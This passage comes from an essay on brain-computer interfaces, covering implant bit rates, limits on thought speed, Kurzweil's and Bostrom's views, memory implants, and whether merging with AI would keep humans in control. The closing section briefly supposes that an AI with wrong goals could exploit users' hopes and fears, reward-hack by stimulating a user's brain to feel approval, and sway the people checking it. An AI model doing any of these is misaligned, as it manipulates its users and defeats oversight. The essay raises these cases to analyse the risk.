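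The measured rate depends as much on the test as on the formula. Neuralink reports that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second on its cursor test, that several of its participants have reached that range, and that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) used a different pointing task, on which people with a mouse managed only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second. Brainfingers, which reads electrical signals from the forehead through a headband, scored 0.3 to 0.5 on that task, between a tenth and a twentieth of the mouse's rate. The two tests define a bit differently, so the lower mouse scores don't necessarily mean that these people were worse with a mouse than those in Neuralink's test. Neuralink's results are impressive because its participants come close to mouse users on the same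 test.

### Implants compared with typing and speech

Words are easier to compare than clicks, but how much information a word carries depends on how predictable it is. Most readers can guess the word after "the cat sat on the", so it carries little. Zheng and Meister use an old estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries about one bit per character. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 characters a second, or about 10 bits a second.

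| Way of producing words | Words a minute | Bits a second, at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|
| Clear narration | 160 | 13.3 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink participants typing with imagined fingers (company figure) | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, 2024 | about 32 | 2.7 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |

A Neuralink user who scores 10 bits a second with a cursor hasn't matched the typist, because the cursor test treats all its targets as equally likely. If her letters were scored the same way, each would count for 4.7 bits, and her 10 letters a second would come to 47 bits a second. But she would type random letters much more slowly, because expert typists rely on knowing what usually comes next.

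The speech implants record from brain areas that control the mouth and throat while the user tries to talk. A decoder estimates the attempted sounds, and a language model helps turn them into likely words. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) reported 62 words a minute. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, about 24 per cent of the output was wrong. Limiting the vocabulary to 50 words cut errors to about 9 per cent but excluded most of what a user might want to say.

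*An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reports far better accuracy. The implant decoded up to 97.5 per cent of words correctly from a 125,000-word vocabulary for a man with the nerve disease ALS. He spoke at about 32 words a minute, so in theory he conveyed less per minute than the faster speaker. Most people would still rather have his implant, because the faster speaker's listeners can't tell which quarter of the words are wrong and have to keep asking. Each study involved only one person, so others might not get the same results.

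The best of these implants are still slower than ordinary communication, though the gap is narrowing. They give a voice to people who had lost theirs, which is very valuable at any speed. But to support the claim that healthy people need an implant to keep up with AI, implants would have to convey information much faster than people can by speaking or using their hands.

### Do people think at about 10 bits a second?

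Zheng and Meister argue that slow thought limits how fast information can pass between a brain and a computer. When measuring information, they count only differences that matter to a task. A typist may hit a key hard or softly, but the same letter appears, so the force doesn't count. Meister explained the idea to The Transmitter by asking how many different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second. The answer is about 1,000, and choosing one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

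This could mean that fingers are slow, so the two researchers looked for tasks in which people mostly take information in, without having to type or speak at the same time. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning which one it is takes 65 bits. A champion did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or nearly 18 bits a second.

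The senses gather far more information than human behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the eye's 6 million cone cells, which detect colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so one eye's cones can together transmit about 1.6 billion. That is about a hundred million times the information rate of human behaviour, and the researchers say nobody can fully explain the gap. Part of the reason seems to be that the brain processes a whole scene at once but can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

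"The Unbearable Slowness of Being", a paper by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, uses the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich stream of thoughts that a faster connection could transmit. At any moment a person could think any of about a thousand things, so she feels as if she is thinking them all, when she is thinking only one. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk with an implant would communicate at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit that neural engineering may be unable to bypass.

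The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister's own survey of tasks ranges from about 5 bits a second for simple choices to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It includes two estimates for speech, about 13 bits a second and, in a study of 17 languages, 39. They differ because researchers disagree about how much of speech is predictable. With a limit of 40 bits a second, an implant could be several times faster than a keyboard, but it could not provide the thousandfold gains that talk of merging with a superintelligence tends to suggest.

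The best-known objection is that people do far more than they consciously decide to do. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, said the estimate omitted the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a trip. Counting those would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told *The New York Times* in an interview that New Savanna (2024) quotes. He and Andrew Pruszynski made this objection in a published reply in 2025. Sauerbrei nonetheless called the original argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

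Paradromics's *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* estimates that movement carries about 465 bits of information a second. It takes 14 major groups of joints, gives each only 10 possible positions and samples them 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). The arithmetic is right, but the result exaggerates the information in movement because it treats each joint as free to jump to any position at any moment. A bent knee will almost certainly still be bent a tenth of a second later, and a walker's legs move together in a regular pattern.

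In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021), Lam and Zénon had already pointed out that earlier claims of a constant human rate relied on simple tasks with a few separate choices. A person following a moving target needs almost no new information for the predictable part of its path, so they suggested a better measure that counts only the surprises. By that standard, walking along a smooth pavement might involve little new information, and stumbling much more. We can't determine these amounts from the figure of 465 or from a measurement of typing.

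Paradromics has a commercial reason to defend high-capacity implants, but its other argument is good. People want to see the Grand Canyon, not only hear it described, and telling a robot to play golf is not the same as playing it. Zheng and Meister suggest that many disabled people could get by with spoken descriptions and a few voice commands, but this may complete a task while losing much of what made it worth doing. Paradromics largely agrees with its opponents about Musk's claim, however. It says that because the mind is slow relative to the body, stories of transcendence that assume people are limited by their input and output seem to be wrong.

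Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. This leaves room for Musk's argument. The speedcubing and card results make such a stream less likely because those tasks need little movement, but both involve memorising, which may have its own limit. Only an interface that let someone reliably express more than she could say or type would settle the question, and no published implant has done this.

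### What a faster connection would speed up

Slow output limits people who can't move or speak, and a faster implant helps them communicate and act. More detailed recordings of brain activity can also give them smooth control of an arm's path and grip, whereas a cruder device offers only left, right and stop.

A healthy user has less to gain. Suppose she spends five minutes working out what she wants an AI agent to do, then dictates a 60-word request. At 160 words a minute, dictation takes about 23 seconds. An implant that sent the request instantly would save about 7 per cent of her total time. If she had to check the decoded version before sending it, she would save less.

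A supporter of implants could answer that words are the wrong test, because an implant might one day directly read a mental picture, such as a staircase that would take an architect an hour to draw. This would help, but perhaps less than she expects. People tend to feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail when they see only the centre of it clearly, and a mental picture may be just as sketchy. She may spend part of the hour deciding where the staircase goes.

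Implants could also pick up things that the user never tries to convey. Jiang compares a high-capacity BCI to a side-channel probe, a tool for learning about a system from the signals it gives off while working. The implant might detect tiredness, surprise, a slight preference or a word that she considers and rejects. An AI could use these signals to guess what she wants, which might reduce the number of instructions she has to give. But a word that becomes active in her brain isn't yet her answer, and she may cancel a movement after preparing it. Until she chooses and confirms something, she hasn't told the AI anything, even though it has learned about her. Faster implants would probably increase what a machine can learn about its user much more than what she can deliberately tell it.

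### Sending information into the brain

The flow of information from computer to brain matters at least as much for a merger, because the AI would produce most of the new thinking. People can already take in words faster than they produce them. In Zheng and Meister's survey, the rate for reading is 28 to 45 bits a second, several times the rate for typing. An AI can write far faster than people read, so reading speed often limits how fast a conversation with it can go.

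To write to the brain, a device sends small pulses of current through electrodes to make nearby neurons fire. Users report what they sense, such as a touch on one finger or a flash of light, and engineers gradually work out which pulses produce which sensation. Such stimulation has improved people's control of robotic arms by giving them a sense of touch. Cochlear implants let many deaf people follow speech, partly because they stimulate the auditory nerve, and engineers understand fairly well how that nerve represents sound.

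Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister note that for decades everyone who received a retinal implant remained legally blind, and that the leading companies closed and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes. A trial published in 2025 tested a newer retinal implant, PRIMA, in people who had lost their central vision to age-related disease. The implant restored part of that vision, and most of the 32 patients who completed a year could read more letters on an eye chart than before, though their sight remained far from normal.

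*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (2014) describes an experiment that illustrates how little information people could send without surgery. A person in India used a BCI to choose a string of bits, which went by email to France. There, a machine held against the receiver's head delivered magnetic pulses that either did or didn't make him see a flash of light. The messages were "hola" and "ciao". Each word took 20 bits, and the researchers sent every bit seven times to guard against errors, so four letters required 140 signals. The receiver perceived only flashes, and software decoded the word from his reports of them.

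Writing to the brain lags far behind reading from it, partly because a decoder can learn that a pattern usually goes with moving right without anyone knowing why, and the user can correct it when it is wrong. A device that writes a thought has to produce the right pattern itself. Each pulse of current affects many neurons at once, while the idea of a holiday in Lisbon probably involves cells scattered across the brain in an arrangement that differs from person to person. If the pattern were slightly wrong, the user might not be able to tell that the thought differed from the one the AI had sent.

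Skills would also be hard to transfer. Jiang considers copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would fit the pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, which differ from the other person's. Stimulation might speed up the second person's practice but wouldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain, and nobody has shown that one can. Experimental memory implants help people remember what they are already learning and don't supply new knowledge.

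At the end of 2026, implants can read a sentence that a person is trying to say, at up to half the speed of a good typist, but none can send a sentence into the brain. A user still has to see, hear or feel an AI's answer and understand it at her own pace.

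## Could a brain connected to AI become superintelligent?

Even if a device could write sentences into a person's brain, it might not make that person more intelligent. Pugnet hopes that brain interfaces will widen the bandwidth between mind and machine, "and ultimately of the mind itself", but these are separate achievements. A chemist with a very fast connection to an AI could learn in a moment that her reaction had failed because of a trace of water. If she had a better mind, she would see for herself why the water mattered and use that to design the next reaction.

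To improve her mind in this way, an implant would have to read what she was thinking about. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues recovered the gist of stories from brain scans of three people, after recording each for 16 hours. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that four people with paralysis said silently to themselves, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. Both systems recover language, but a chemist with a hunch that something is wrong in the flask may not have put it into words yet.

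A computer would then have to translate the hunch for the AI. An AI model stores a concept as a long list of numbers, while her brain represents it as a pattern of activity across many cells, which changes as she learns. The device would also have to write the AI's result back into her brain in a form it could use.

The chemist would then have to learn to reason with the result instead of just consulting it. A tourist with a phrase book can look up words but usually can't follow a joke. She would have to combine the AI's knowledge with what she already knew, notice when something didn't fit, and have it come to mind without asking for it.

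### Kurzweil's extra layers of cortex

Kurzweil wants to extend the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain where most human reasoning happens. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that nanotechnology will add layers of virtual neurons simulated by computers in the cloud. This would give people millions of times the computing power they were born with, and he still expects it around 2045.

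The first step would be to connect the brain to AI. In the 2013 Fortune interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, Kurzweil described devices the size of blood cells that would travel through the bloodstream into the brain in the 2030s. In an excerpt from his 2024 book that appeared on the Vietnamese news site Znews, he still gives that decade, calls the devices nanobots and says they would need no surgery.

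In the excerpt, Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second. He argues that an interface could ignore most of these, because they happen below the upper layers of the neocortex or control things like digestion. He concludes that the nanobots would need only millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections. This figure doesn't follow from the number of operations, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

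Computing power is no longer the main constraint. *How Long Before Superintelligence*, an early paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports that the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could do 1.5 trillion operations a second, about a 67th of Kurzweil's figure for one brain. By 2023, $1,000 of hardware could do 130 trillion, Kurzweil writes in a passage on the Goodreads page *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*. If his figures are right, a $1,000 computer already matches the brain's raw computation.

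Connections between brains and computers are much scarcer. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes. In 2024 the company Precision Neuroscience briefly laid 4,096 on the surface of a patient's brain during surgery. The US military's research agency, DARPA, has funded work towards an interface that would record from a million neurons and stimulate 100,000. By comparison, about a million nerve fibres leave each eye and roughly 200 million connect the two halves of the brain, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec in *The Senses Have No Future*.

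| Connection | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Neuralink's first human implant | 1,024 electrodes |
| Precision Neuroscience's temporary arrays | 4,096 electrodes |
| DARPA's goal for recording | 1 million neurons |
| One optic nerve | 1 million fibres |
| Kurzweil's requirement | Millions to tens of millions of connections |
| Link between the brain's two halves | 200 million fibres |

An electrode, a neuron and a fibre aren't equivalent, but the gap is so large that it remains even after allowing for their differences. Going from 1,024 connections to 10 million takes just over 13 doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 13 doublings would take more than 90 years.

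Neuralink plans to go much faster than the historical trend. In 2025 it set a target of more than 25,000 channels per implant by the end of 2028, which would mean doubling the number about every 13 months from its first human operation. If it kept up that pace, it would reach 10 million in about 2038. Kurzweil's date is therefore possible if Neuralink's hopeful plan works out, but very unlikely if the historical trend continues. Neither the plan nor the trend involves nanobots, and nobody has shown that a nanobot can do this job in a living brain.

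More connections would matter only if the extra cortex made people think better. Kurzweil told Fortune that the neocortex contains about 300 million "pattern recognizers", groups of neurons that each respond to a particular pattern. An external neocortex could more than triple the number available to each person, according to MIT Sloan. Kurzweil compares this to the growth of the neocortex about two million years ago, which he credits with making our ancestors human. He thinks people with extra cortex would be as far beyond us as we are beyond monkeys. In the Znews excerpt, he imagines that a monkey watching a film might recognise that people are talking, but couldn't follow the dialogue or work out from the armour that the story is set in the Middle Ages.

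The comparison is weaker than it looks, because our ancestors grew up with their extra neocortex and learned to use the whole brain together, rather than receiving the addition as adults. If virtual neurons started blank, their owner might need years to train them, because they could learn only as fast as she had new experiences. If they came already trained, they would be an AI with knowledge of its own, and connecting them to her would raise the original problem again. Linking the monkey's brain to a film critic's, for example, might not help the monkey understand the film, even though the critic would understand it.

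### Bostrom's objections

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought brain interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the medical risks. Electrodes can cause infections and bleeding, and in one study Parkinson's patients with deep-brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A patient may accept such risks for relief from a severe disability, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return. Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant by using a computer the usual way.

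Better surgery could answer the medical objection, but not Bostrom's view that the senses already deliver plenty of data. He put the capacity of the retina at nearly 10 million bits a second, which fits Moravec's description of a million fibres that follow changes about ten times a second. Someone reading a novel takes in at most 45 bits a second, according to estimates collected by Zheng and Meister. That is a tiny fraction of what the eye can send, and the delay comes from understanding the words.

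The eye sends its signals to the visual cortex, a large area of the brain that specialises in making sense of them. An implant that delivered data elsewhere would need something else to interpret it. Bostrom argued that more data would hardly speed up thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret data, which make up nearly the whole brain. That would amount to building an artificial brain, and anyone who could do that would already have human-level AI and could run it on a computer without surgery.

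This is a strong argument against an implant that works like a faster screen. It is less decisive against Kurzweil, who wants to add machinery for understanding as well as data. Engineers might also learn to build some parts of a mind well before others. During that period, which could be short, a hybrid could outperform both a brain and a machine because each would supply what the other lacked. But AI in 2026 already writes software and proves theorems without any brain tissue, so a defender of the hybrid has to say which missing part the brain would supply.

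Bostrom's remaining objection is that brains share no common format. Computers can open each other's files because they follow the same standard, but each brain develops its own way of representing concepts. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter, explains that he therefore thought it infeasible to download knowledge from one brain into another.

In an email exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, Matt Gingell wrote that if everyone's brain used different high-level codes, the prospects for wiring anything to the brain seemed bleak. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: COMP/NEURO* that even a unique code must connect to the emotional system, which varies less from person to person. He thought engineers could look for regularities there and use them to help decode the rest.

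Brain scans support both sides. MRC CBU's *Do you see what I see* (2014) describes an experiment in which Ian Charest and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte showed people photographs from their own lives and unfamiliar ones. Each person's brain represented the objects uniquely, in patterns that reflected how similar that person judged the objects to be.

Newer work suggests that the differences are partly in layout. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used scans of people looking at natural scenes to learn a separate code for each person. They could then translate one person's code into another's by rotating it, without any examples of matching scans. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so if "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "chair" in one person's code, the same is roughly true in the other's, even though different cells respond. A study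 of 394 twins, *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), also found common representations in brains with different layouts. The layouts were more heritable, while the representations depended more on the environment people grew up in.

Bostrom was therefore probably too pessimistic about translation, at least for what people see. A computer trained on data from many brains might need only a short session to adjust to a new one. But the scans average the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and a visual scene is simpler than a chemist's theory. The studies also tested only reading neural codes, not writing them, and knowing roughly how a concept relates to others doesn't show which cells a device would have to activate to write it.

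### Implants that improve memory

The nearest thing to an implant that improves thinking is one that improves memory. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. While the patients are in hospital, researchers can give them memory tests and try stimulating the brain through the same electrodes.

In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a brain structure that forms new memories, in eight such patients. They recorded each patient's neurons during a picture-matching task and built a mathematical model of the firing patterns that went with correct answers. They then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns while the patient studied new pictures. Performance improved over its starting level by 37 per cent in a test with a short delay, and by 35 per cent in a second test with delays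 of up to 75 minutes.

The same year, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues described a closed-loop system, which monitors the brain and responds to its state. They asked 25 patients to learn lists of words. When a program predicted from a patient's brain activity that she would forget a word, the system stimulated the side of her brain. This raised the chance of remembering a word by about 15 per cent, so someone who would have remembered 20 words would remember about 23.

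Timing and location seem to matter a great deal. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus or a nearby area in 49 patients without this kind of guidance, and the patients' memory got worse. A later test of the hippocampal prosthesis, in 14 patients, used fixed patterns of stimulation meant to help them remember particular kinds of image. Memory changed in about a fifth of cases, and in some of those it got worse.

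These gains could help people with brain injuries or dementia. But many people with epilepsy already have poor memories, so the implants may be able to restore normal function but not exceed it. The implants also add no knowledge. They help a patient remember a picture she has seen, but she still has to work out what it means. A perfect version would give her a superb memory but wouldn't make her superintelligent.

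Nobody has published a comparable trial of a memory implant in healthy people, because opening a healthy skull would be hard to justify. Researchers have to use weaker methods from outside the head. In a 2025 study in *PLOS Biology*, George Zacharopoulos, Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues gave 72 people five days of mathematics training, along with either weak electrical noise through the scalp or a sham treatment. Stimulation over the front of the brain helped people learn to calculate, but only those with weaker connections between the frontal and parietal regions, who usually learn less well. The method may help weaker learners catch up, but the study doesn't show that it can take the best learners beyond what people can already do.

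### Brains that nature has already joined

Each half of the human brain could support a good deal of thinking. The corpus callosum, a bundle of fibres, connects the halves so well that people experience themselves as one thinker. Surgeons have cut it in some patients to stop severe seizures from spreading. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found that if they flashed a word to such a patient's right hemisphere, he might say he had seen nothing, even as he picked out the matching object with his left hand.

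Some philosophers and scientists conclude that split-brain surgery leaves two minds in one head. Yaïr Pinto and colleagues challenged this in 2017 with two patients who could report that an object had appeared anywhere in their field of vision, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But the patients couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Each patient seemed to still answer as one person, even though their perception was divided.

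The normal brain supports the case for merging, because it shows that a wide enough connection can make two capable parts into one thinker. But the two hemispheres are unusually well suited to each other. They work at the same speed and have exchanged signals since before birth. Joining them also doesn't multiply intelligence. Most patients score about as well on ordinary intelligence tests after the connection is cut as before, and some children who lose an entire hemisphere to surgery grow up to speak and hold jobs.

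A link between two people's brains is much rarer. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. Their family and doctors have described one twin responding to what the other sees, feels or tastes. When doctors flashed a light into one twin's eyes, they detected a response in the other's brain. The twins have also said they can talk to each other silently.

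Most of this evidence comes from relatives and journalists, since scientists have run few controlled tests. If the accounts are right, living tissue can carry some experiences between brains without a decoder. But the twins are still two people with separate personalities, who disagree about food and sometimes quarrel. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that sharing sensations has made either of them more intelligent. Their brains also came from the same genes and grew up connected, which are advantages an AI would lack.

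A person with an AI implant might be in a position like the twins'. She could have direct access to some of what the AI detected, and perhaps to its conclusions, while the two went on thinking separately. A connection that carried much more information might make them more like the two hemispheres of a brain, but there is no natural case of a brain joined to something far faster than itself.

### Adding to the brain or replacing it

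Engineers could add artificial parts to a healthy brain or replace parts of it. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, quickly rejects replacement because the skull limits the size of the new part, which couldn't grow to keep up with AI. This objection is stronger against replacing brain tissue with new tissue than with electronics, since a computer that took over the work of some neurons could be outside the head.

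Most of the paper compares three add-ons: a BCI, a brain organoid and a combination of the two. An organoid is a small piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and surgeons would attach it to the patient's own brain. Kitamura uses a formal model with assumptions about each add-on, and has no experimental data.

In the model, a BCI can add any amount of processing power, but the person's own brain still has to do the thinking that makes her consent real. She can exchange information with the machine only as fast as her brain can handle it. If she can properly judge ten proposals an hour, she can give informed consent to only ten, even if a better machine produces a thousand. Added brain tissue raises this limit, because Kitamura counts it as part of her. It also puts her identity at risk, and the model assumes this risk grows with the amount of tissue. Kitamura therefore favours combining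 a BCI with added tissue, which requires less tissue because the machine supplies some of the power.

The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. If an AI could be part of her mind, as the extended mind thesis allows, its judgement might count towards her consent and the limit would disappear. If lab-grown tissue could have thoughts of its own, attaching it might not raise the limit. The paper also treats a limit on consent as a limit on ability when it concludes that a BCI can't keep up with advanced AI. The joint system could still solve the problem, but she couldn't approve its actions with full understanding.

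Added brain tissue would also have trouble keeping up with AI, which the model assumes improves exponentially. If AI matched one brain today and doubled in power every year, in ten years it would match 1,024 brains. Matching it with tissue alone would require another 1,023 brains' worth, which would weigh nearly 1.4 tonnes and work only at the speed of living neurons.

### What would a slow brain do in a fast mind?

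In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon objected that a slow biological part would have nothing to do in a fast hybrid. Kurzweil's own forecast illustrates the problem, since in the Znews excerpt he expects people to think on a foundation millions of times faster than living tissue. If the machine part of a joint mind ran a million times faster than the brain, it could do almost six days' worth of human thinking in the half second a person takes to react. The machine could wait for the person and lose nearly all its speed, as Amdahl's law implies, or continue without the person and report the results later.

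A slow part of a system can still be useful. Hormones act over minutes or hours and still affect what people want and how they think. A ship's owner may speak to the captain once a month and still decide where the ship goes. The brain's slowness would make it useless only if the machine could also do everything the brain does, at least as well. So defenders and critics of the slowness objection disagree mainly about whether the brain would have anything the machine lacked.

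One reply is that the human part would supply the goals and values. Kurzweil's comparison with evolution supports this, because the older parts of the brain still produce hunger, fear and affection alongside the neocortex. People use their cleverest reasoning to get food and look after their children. An artificial cortex might serve a human brain in the same way.

But a fast machine couldn't check every decision with her. It would probably build a model of her preferences and use that, returning to her only when its predictions were uncertain or she had changed her mind. If the model were good, the joint system would act on her values even while she slept. She would have a superintelligence working for her without becoming superintelligent herself, just as a ship's owner can have authority over a voyage without learning to navigate.

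A related reply is that the human part would supply experience. Nobody knows whether an AI can feel anything. If it can't, the brain might be the only part of the hybrid that could enjoy music or suffer pain, which would be a very good reason to keep it. But this wouldn't make the person more intelligent, just as loving a symphony doesn't necessarily enable someone to write one. To experience a superintelligent thought as their own, the person would need to understand it, not only feel pleased that the machine had produced it.

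Other defenders expect the brain to adapt, and some evidence supports them. People who receive cochlear implants often hear speech poorly at first and improve over months. In 2013 Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis connected an infrared detector to the part of a rat's brain that handles touch. Within about a month, the rats learned to find infrared light, which they can't normally see. An adult rat's brain can therefore learn to use a kind of signal that its ancestors never had.

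This is the most promising reply for someone who wants to become more intelligent herself. An implant might let her sense patterns in data as easily as she now hears a wrong note, and reason with them without consulting anything. But the rats learned to use one simple signal, with the same brains they had before. Adaptation can change what neurons represent, but it doesn't make them fire a million times faster. It could make her perhaps better than any living person at some tasks and still leave her far behind the machine at most others. Children who receive cochlear implants early usually do better than those who wait, so the most complete adaptation might have to begin before a person is old enough to choose it.

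The last reply is that the brain would indeed become too slow, but could be gradually replaced with artificial parts. If each part did exactly what the old tissue had done, the resulting mind would reason as the person had. Running it faster would make it only what Vinge called weakly superhuman, so it still could not understand a problem that the person could never have understood.

To become superintelligent in the fuller sense, the mind would need better parts, not just faster copies of its existing ones. The result would be like Bostrom's artificial brain, except that engineers would build it inside a living person. Even if all her original abilities survived, they could soon be a tiny share of the whole. The resulting mind might far exceed any human in nearly every field. Whether she had become that mind or had only supplied its starting point depends on whether a person can survive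 such a replacement.

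## Would merging make superintelligent AI safer?

Many supporters of merging care more about surviving superintelligent AI than about becoming superintelligent themselves. They fear that AI will be able to run companies, armies and governments better than people can, and that people will lose control of it. People could lose control because an AI pursues goals nobody intended. They could also lose it gradually to AI that does what they ask, if they stop keeping track of the decisions it makes for them. Merging could do more to prevent this gradual loss of control than to protect people from an AI with the wrong goals.

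### Keeping pace with faster machines

Musk argues that people with implants could keep pace with AI and so would not lose control of it. It is doubtful that an implant could do this, since the brain might slow the joint system down. Even if it could, merged people would still have to compete with AI that has no human part. A company could make a thousand copies of such an AI overnight, and the copies would not need surgery or be slowed by a brain.

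A small lead might also grow. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained how in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Suppose a system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its power, and a pure AI starts 10 per cent ahead of a merged group. When the group's power has grown fivefold, the AI is 83 per cent ahead. When the group's power has grown tenfold, the AI is 11 times as powerful as the group. Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this, but if it does, merged people would be safe only if they were almost as capable as the best machine from the start.

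Buterin still favours merging, partly because he also fears the main alternative, a world government powerful enough to prevent superintelligent AI. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he argued that someone will eventually build one unless such a government can detect and stop every small group that tries, and that this government could become an inescapable dictatorship. He thought people who use tools with their hands could not compete with a mind a thousand times faster. Brain interfaces would shorten each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. According to FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin* (2023), he expected this to preserve some "meaningful agency" for humans.

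This is a better argument than Musk's because it doesn't require people to match the machine at everything, only to stay involved in its decisions. But a faster link wouldn't make a person think faster, so a rival whose AI doesn't consult anyone would still get ahead. The person would have to choose between keeping her agency and losing the competition, or letting the AI decide more by itself. Buterin seems to accept that an interface alone would not be enough, since the later stages of his plan include biological improvements to the brain and perhaps uploading. Wiblin said he suspected merging was a "vain hope".

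### Understanding what the AI is doing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, reached the idea of merging by asking what could go wrong if AI turned out well. In November 2025 he discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He imagined a world in which everyone has a high income and an AI that does their bidding. The AI earns money for its owner, argues for her interests in politics and sends her a short report. She replies, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever worried that she "is no longer a participant". He had just pointed out that political arrangements don't last, and he called her position precarious.

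His solution was for people to become part AI with "some kind of Neuralink++", although he said twice that he didn't like it. The AI's understanding would pass to the person "wholesale", so she would be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. His reasoning depends on three premises, which together imply that people will eventually need such a link. People are secure in the long run only if they take part in the decisions that affect them. They can take part only if they understand those decisions. Once AI is far ahead of them, only a direct link can give them that understanding.

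The worry is realistic, because people already approve work they haven't examined, as reviewers did at the software firm that doubled its output. But the argument shows only that people need understanding, not that understanding is enough. A woman with Sutskever's link might understand perfectly why her AI was selling her house and still be unable to stop it. To share control, she would also need the power to overrule the AI.

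People might remain participants without an implant, through courts, elections and rights to switch AI systems off. A shareholder, for example, can dismiss a manager whose work she only half understands, because the law and the company's rules give her that power. These protections would weaken as the AI's decisions became harder to judge, which is why Sutskever wants more than these protections.

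A link might even make disagreement less likely, because a person who received all of the AI's understanding might also receive its confidence. *Alignment as Neural Integration* compares human-AI interfaces with the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that helps to detect conflicts between signals. A chat window only passes messages, so the user can miss a fluent mistake. The essay calls for an interface that keeps a lasting model of the user's values and earlier positions and compares the AI's output with it. That might help, but someone would have to make sure that the model was accurate and that the AI couldn't alter it. Researchers can't yet test any of this on people. One reason, according to *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the MIT Media Lab, is that the technology is immature.

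Sutskever offered merging as an answer to what might happen long after the first very powerful AI systems arrive, not as a defence against hostile AI. He said those first systems would still need to care about all sentient life. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how to impose one.

### Connecting to an AI with the wrong goals

Some supporters hope that merging could solve the alignment problem. Pugnet contrasts "alignment-by-control", which restrains a machine from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to it directly. The manifesto predicts that control can work for the next few years but that only integration will last. One proposed method is to train AI on brain signals, so that it learns directly what people want instead of inferring it from what they write and do.

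This could be useful when someone agrees to a plan while feeling uneasy about it, because an AI that detected the unease could ask her what was wrong. But an AI could know what people want without wanting it for them. Better information would then make it more dangerous, as it does a confidence trickster who studies his victims' hopes and fears.

A link that can write to the brain adds another risk. Suppose an AI's training rewards it whenever its user approves of a plan, and her implant can both detect approval and stimulate her brain. The AI could then get its reward by stimulating her brain to make her feel approval, instead of by making better plans.

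People would need good evidence that an AI was aligned before connecting it to anyone's brain, but with that evidence they would have less need of the connection for safety. A defender of merging could answer that alignment comes in degrees, so people could connect to a weak AI that was safe enough, use the joint mind to align a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process. This avoids the problem if they can detect a failure at each step, but the previous AI might have affected the judgement of the people doing the checking. Checks by people without implants would help until the AI became too advanced for them to understand.

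### Starting from human motives

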